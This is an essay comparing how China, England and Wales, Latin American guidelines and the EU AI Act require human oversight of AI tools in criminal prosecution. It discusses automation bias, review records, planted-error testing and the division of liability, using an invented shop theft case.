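Most rules on AI in prosecution rely on human oversight, the system of rules, training, records and powers within which a person reviews the output. Officials use the phrase in at least four senses. Suppose that, in the invented shop theft case, software drafts a summary of Mara Lind's file. Human oversight could mean that a prosecutor signs the summary, or that she has the power to override it by changing or rejecting the text. It could also mean that she examines the summary by opening the till log and watching the video, or that she has to answer for it if a judge later asks why it left out the declined card.

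Signing a document, examining it, having the authority to change it and being accountable for it can each happen without the others. A prosecutor can sign a summary she hasn't read, or have the power to reject it but only ten minutes for the whole file. A trainee may examine everything and have no authority to change the charge. The head of an office may have to answer for a brief she never saw. Errors are found only if someone examines the output, so it matters whether a rule requires examination or just assumes it will happen.

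### China

The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI in the courts in 2022. Sprick quotes their central rule, that AI should never replace a judge in making a decision, however far the technology advances. Under the opinions, the software's output is reference material, the judge remains responsible for the decision, and users can decline the software's help. The opinions include no rule on what a judge has to read before adopting a draft.

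Sprick thinks judges may find it comforting to "share responsibility" with AI in difficult or politically sensitive cases. The opinions formally rule this out, but a judge who is solely accountable for a decision might still follow the software, because a mistake that matches its output is probably easier to excuse than one that departs from it.

The opinions apply to courts. Procuratorates commonly describe their own approach as the human leading and the machine assisting. That description covers both a prosecutor who reads a hundred volumes of evidence and one who only presses the confirm button on every paragraph. The Criminal Procedure Law is much stricter. It requires the prosecutor to question the suspect and check the evidence, even if software has summarised the file.

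The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the country's economic planning commission in October 2025, set more detailed rules. Government departments should test a model before launch, show users a warning about its limits, label its output, keep logs and audit them regularly. Manual review is one of several measures the guidelines list against hallucinations, along with automatic controls and comparing the answers of several models, and departments choose which are reasonable.

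The guidelines also limit models to a "supportive" role. But the uses they recommend include software that gives law enforcement staff "targeted case handling recommendations", so proposing an outcome seems to count as support.

The guidelines probably don't bind procuratorates. They are a "basic reference" for government departments and don't mention courts or procuratorates, which are separate from the government under China's constitution. A procuratorate could still choose to follow them. Under the guidelines, county-level governments should, in principle, use models from the level above instead of building their own. The procuratorate of Jinghai District had installed its own DeepSeek model eight months before the guidelines. Had it followed this rule, it would probably have had to use a model from the city of Tianjin, which a larger office would be better able to test.

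### England and Wales

In its mission statement on AI, the Crown Prosecution Service promises to "uphold the highest legal and service standards" and to use AI ethically to make justice more efficient. These aims don't give reviewers a specific task. The CPS is more specific about its letter-drafting tool, for which it requires a staff review that includes some examination, signing and the power to override, but it hasn't published what the accuracy check involves.

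For charging decisions, the Code for Crown Prosecutors matters more than any statement on AI. A prosecutor who adopted a model's proposed charge without applying the Code's two-stage test herself would break the Code, even though it wasn't written with language models in mind.

It would be hard to prove whether a prosecutor had thought about the case herself. A written application of the two-stage test used to be fairly good evidence that she had, because writing it required thinking the case through. A language model can now produce a complete and well-reasoned one in seconds, so a supervisor can infer much less from the document than before.

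### The Americas

The guidelines by Pizarro Zúñiga come closest to requiring all four kinds of oversight. Under them, prosecutors keep every decision the law assigns to them, and a person must always review the software's output and correct it where necessary. Offices must train staff so that this review is "substantive, not merely formal", and must name the people responsible for each phase of a system's life, from design to updates. Anyone affected by a decision made with AI should learn promptly that the tool exists and what role it played.

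The Justice Studies Center of the Americas, the regional body in Chile that published the guidelines, can't enforce them. Pizarro Zúñiga expects offices to follow national law where it exists and to set their own risk categories where it doesn't. He offers an example with three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that replaces the prosecutor in a substantive decision, or determines the risk of reoffending without human supervision |
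| High risk | Software that supports charges, dismissals or requests for detention, ranks cases, or summarises information for the prosecutor's theory of the case |
| Low risk | Scheduling, digitising, anonymising, internal reports |

Under this scheme, adding human supervision can move a tool from the prohibited category to the high-risk one. This gives an office that wants to keep a prohibited tool a reason to assign someone to supervise it in name only. Pizarro Zúñiga would presumably reject this, since he doubts that nominal oversight protects anyone, but the categories don't define how much supervision is enough.

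His rules on records could help settle that. For every relevant use, an office should be able to reconstruct at least the input data, the model version, the result or recommendation, the human review and the final decision. Software can save all of these automatically except the human review, which is harder to record because an entry reading "reviewed by prosecutor" might satisfy the rule without showing that anyone examined the file. In Lind's case, a better entry would be "opened till log, watched video, added declined card to summary". The prosecutor could write it in perhaps 20 seconds, and a supervisor could compare it with the software's log of which documents she had opened.

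### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in binding law. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the deployer, which here would be the prosecution office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

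The AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The Act names no other bias, even though reviewers may also trust good output too little. It also omits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, which may matter more when software proposes a criminal sentence.

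Read literally, Articles 14 and 26 require that a prosecutor be able to examine and override the output, but neither clearly requires her to open the file in each case. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on awareness of automation bias as a duty to notify, which a line on the screen would satisfy. They argue that this would be wrong because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to make automation bias less likely. Their reading seems better, but courts can't settle the question until the duty applies.

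The duty doesn't apply yet. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision made compliance harder than expected. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI in areas such as law enforcement and justice now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

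The amended transitional rules, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, give older high-risk systems intended for public authorities more time to comply, until 2 August 2030. If a prosecution office installed a charging tool in November 2027 and the tool's design didn't change significantly, the office might use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties applied.

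The amendment also weakened a separate training duty that covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, and a short online course might be sufficient.

### A letter and a charge

The rules differ most clearly when applied to two tools, one that drafts letters to victims and witnesses and one that reads a case file and proposes a charge.

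| Rules | Drafts a letter | Proposes a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government guidelines, if a procuratorate followed them | Warning, label, log and some check on content | Much the same |
| CPS rules | Trained staff check and approve the letter | The prosecutor must apply the two-stage test herself |
| Pizarro Zúñiga | Usually low risk, with basic records and periodic checks | High risk, with testing before use and substantive review |
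| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk, but with a possible gap |

Pizarro Zúñiga classes automated systems that send case information to victims of domestic violence or sexual crimes as high risk if the accused lives with the victim or close enough to impersonate them online. The same letter with a hearing date may be routine for one victim and dangerous for another, so the reviewer has to check who might read it as well as whether the date is right.

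Under the AI Act, whether a charging tool is high-risk depends on two lists of uses. The law enforcement list includes evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during a prosecution. The administration of justice list includes helping a "judicial authority" to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, regards predictive decision support in criminal courts as clearly high-risk.

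A tool that weighed the guard's statement against Lind's till log would probably be evaluating the reliability of evidence. A simpler tool might accept the police summary as true and just match it to an offence. The simpler tool might be more dangerous, but it wouldn't obviously fall under any of the law enforcement uses. It does apply the law to a particular case, so it would be high-risk if the prosecutor's office counted as a judicial authority.

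It is uncertain whether prosecutors' offices count as judicial authorities under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on who may issue a European arrest warrant. The court held that a judicial authority need not be a court and can be another body that takes part in criminal justice. But it excluded certain German prosecutors' offices because the executive could influence their decisions. If the same test applied to the AI Act, identical software could be high-risk in one member state and not in another. The draft also excludes tools for the parties to a case and their lawyers, and a prosecutor is usually a party once the case reaches court.

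The draft is clear that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under a listed use, so a supplier can't take a charging tool off the list by adding a confirm button. This is the opposite of Pizarro Zúñiga's scheme and removes the incentive to add a reviewer in name only.

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't profile people and performs only a limited task. Such tasks include converting or sorting documents, polishing work that a person has finished, comparing past decisions for unusual patterns, and preparing material for a later assessment. According to the European Commission, software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case doesn't count as preparatory. Labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is more than a narrow procedural task. A supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a recommendation tool into modules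 that seem harmless, because the Commission would assess them together.

The examples for courts show how hard it is to separate high-risk software from the rest. Software that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence is outside the high-risk category as long as it doesn't evaluate the material, while software that selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript may be inside it. But whoever designed the timeline software has to decide which events belong in a timeline, and a timeline of Lind's visit to the shop that left out the declined card would mislead a judge about as much as a bad summary.

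One exemption covers tools that compare a judge's finished draft with the case file and point out factual questions the draft doesn't address. In Lind's case, such a tool could flag that the draft doesn't mention the till log. The exemption seems well chosen because the judge would use the tool after doing her own reasoning, and it would direct her back to the evidence. Lighter rules could encourage courts to use it.

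The European Commission published the draft in May 2026, and the final version may differ. The draft's best description of real examination also comes from an exemption, which covers software that compares a finished human assessment with past decisions. Such software must not replace or influence that assessment without "proper human review", which the Commission takes to mean that the reviewer considers everything that went into the original assessment together with the software's result. Article 14 would be much stronger if it required the same of someone reviewing a proposed charge.

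Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the exemptions as a whole because providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and no authority has to approve their assessment in advance. The rule on automation bias doesn't apply to exempt systems, although people may rely too heavily on a tool that is only meant to support them.

EU data protection law comes closer to a test of whether a person really made the decision. The Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment concerned credit scores that a German agency supplied to lenders. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even if an employee could decide differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if the provider and deployer had met all their oversight duties under the AI Act.

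The General Data Protection Regulation, which the court was interpreting, doesn't cover prosecutors' criminal work. A separate directive does, and it also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If courts read the directive in the same way, a defence lawyer could argue that a charge was automated because the prosecutor had merely adopted the software's proposal. The lawyer would need evidence that prosecutors accepted wrong proposals as readily as correct ones, not just a high rate of agreement with the software.

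### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 article that Laux and Ruschemeier cite, argues that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed software look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid blame when it goes wrong.

Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results, with reviewers following machines much more closely in some settings than in others. But even reviewers without this bias could be blamed for the effects of a workload their managers set. Suppose an office assigns each prosecutor 40 files a day, and examining a file properly takes 25 minutes. In a seven-hour day, a prosecutor can examine 16 files and can only sign the other 24. By signing those, she breaks the rule that a person must examine every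 output, while the manager who assigned the 40 files breaks no rule.

A rule could require a prosecution office to prove that its review works. Green wants agencies to produce evidence for their form of oversight before they adopt the software.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain why automation bias is difficult to prove under the AI Act. Awareness of the bias is a state of mind. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, since the prosecutor might have made the same mistake without the software. Repeating the decision as an experiment would probably cost too much, and no standard outside the legal process shows which outcome was correct. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at what the reviewers knew about automation bias and whether the time stamps suggest they were paying attention.

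Most of these obstacles arise from trying to explain one decision after it has gone wrong. Requiring the office to test its review in advance would avoid several of them. If the office planted errors in drafts on a normal working day, it would know the correct answers from the start, and nobody would need to establish what a prosecutor was thinking.

For example, a rule might require prosecutors to catch at least 70% of serious errors. If they caught 80 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%, so the office would pass. If they caught only 60, the office would have to assign fewer files, limit the software to simpler tasks or stop using it. The result would depend on the workload, so a manager who assigned 40 files a day would share responsibility for a failure.

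The rule should also limit how many correct findings reviewers change. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a law concerned only with over-reliance gives providers a reason to design systems that make people reject too much. They think the EU may have accepted this to protect human autonomy. In a prosecution, however, rejecting too much could harm a suspect, for example if a prosecutor distrusts a correct note that the till declined the suspect's card.

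Planted errors are a less effective test of review when a prosecutor must choose between two lawful charges. For those choices, an office could give its prosecutors pairs of files that differ in an important fact and check whether they choose different charges.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose including research on automation bias in the technical standards that support the AI Act, perhaps as a checklist of causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each office's actual arrangements could be the best method, but doubt that, given the cost, legislators would require it for every high-risk system. The cost seems easier to justify for software that can help send someone to prison than for most other uses.

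There is still time to write such a standard. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament.

### Who answers for a reviewed error?

Suppose a prosecutor approves the summary without the till log, and a court convicts Lind. The prosecutor who used the software, her supervisor, the office and the supplier could each have prevented this in a different way, so it seems fair to hold each responsible for what they controlled.

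The prosecutor decided whether to open the log. If it was in the file and she had time to read it, she should answer for missing it. The supervisor controlled the workload and any second check. If he approved her decision after reading only the summary, he made the same mistake, and he had more authority than she did. The office chose the software, the training and the amount of testing. The supplier controlled how often the model left out important evidence and whether the screen made those omissions easy to notice.

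Most rules, and most penalties so far, target the person who signs. American courts have mainly sanctioned the prosecutors who filed false citations, although Georgia's Supreme Court also admonished the prosecutor's office. Accounts of these cases mention no penalty for a software company. In China, the Supreme People's Court's opinions leave responsibility with the judge. Holding individuals responsible gives them a strong reason to be careful and prevents them from blaming the algorithm, but it does little to restrain a court that expects each judge to handle 744 cases a year.

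The AI Act spreads responsibility more widely, between a system's provider and its deployer, here the prosecution office. Laux and Ruschemeier show that this could create a problem of its own, because the causes of automation bias don't divide neatly between the two. A prosecutor might miss the till log both because the provider's screen placed it on the last page and because the office gave her only ten minutes. The provider and the office could then blame each other. Records of what the screen showed and how long she had would help to divide the responsibility. An office that developed its own system would normally be both provider and deployer, and couldn't blame a supplier.

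Pizarro Zúñiga wants offices to decide in advance who may authorise a tool and what happens if it fails, including correction, suspension, deactivation and, where appropriate, repair of the harm. He also notes that an office which buys software it can't audit is less able to correct or justify its decisions. Such an office would still be responsible for Lind's charge but couldn't explain why the log was missing.

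An office could reduce this risk by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to provide access to the logs, notice before the model changes, and help tracing other cases after a serious error. Tracing matters because if the software left out a till log in Lind's file, it may have done the same in other shop theft cases, and some of those suspects may already have pleaded guilty. Disciplining the prosecutor who signed Lind's summary wouldn't help the office find them.
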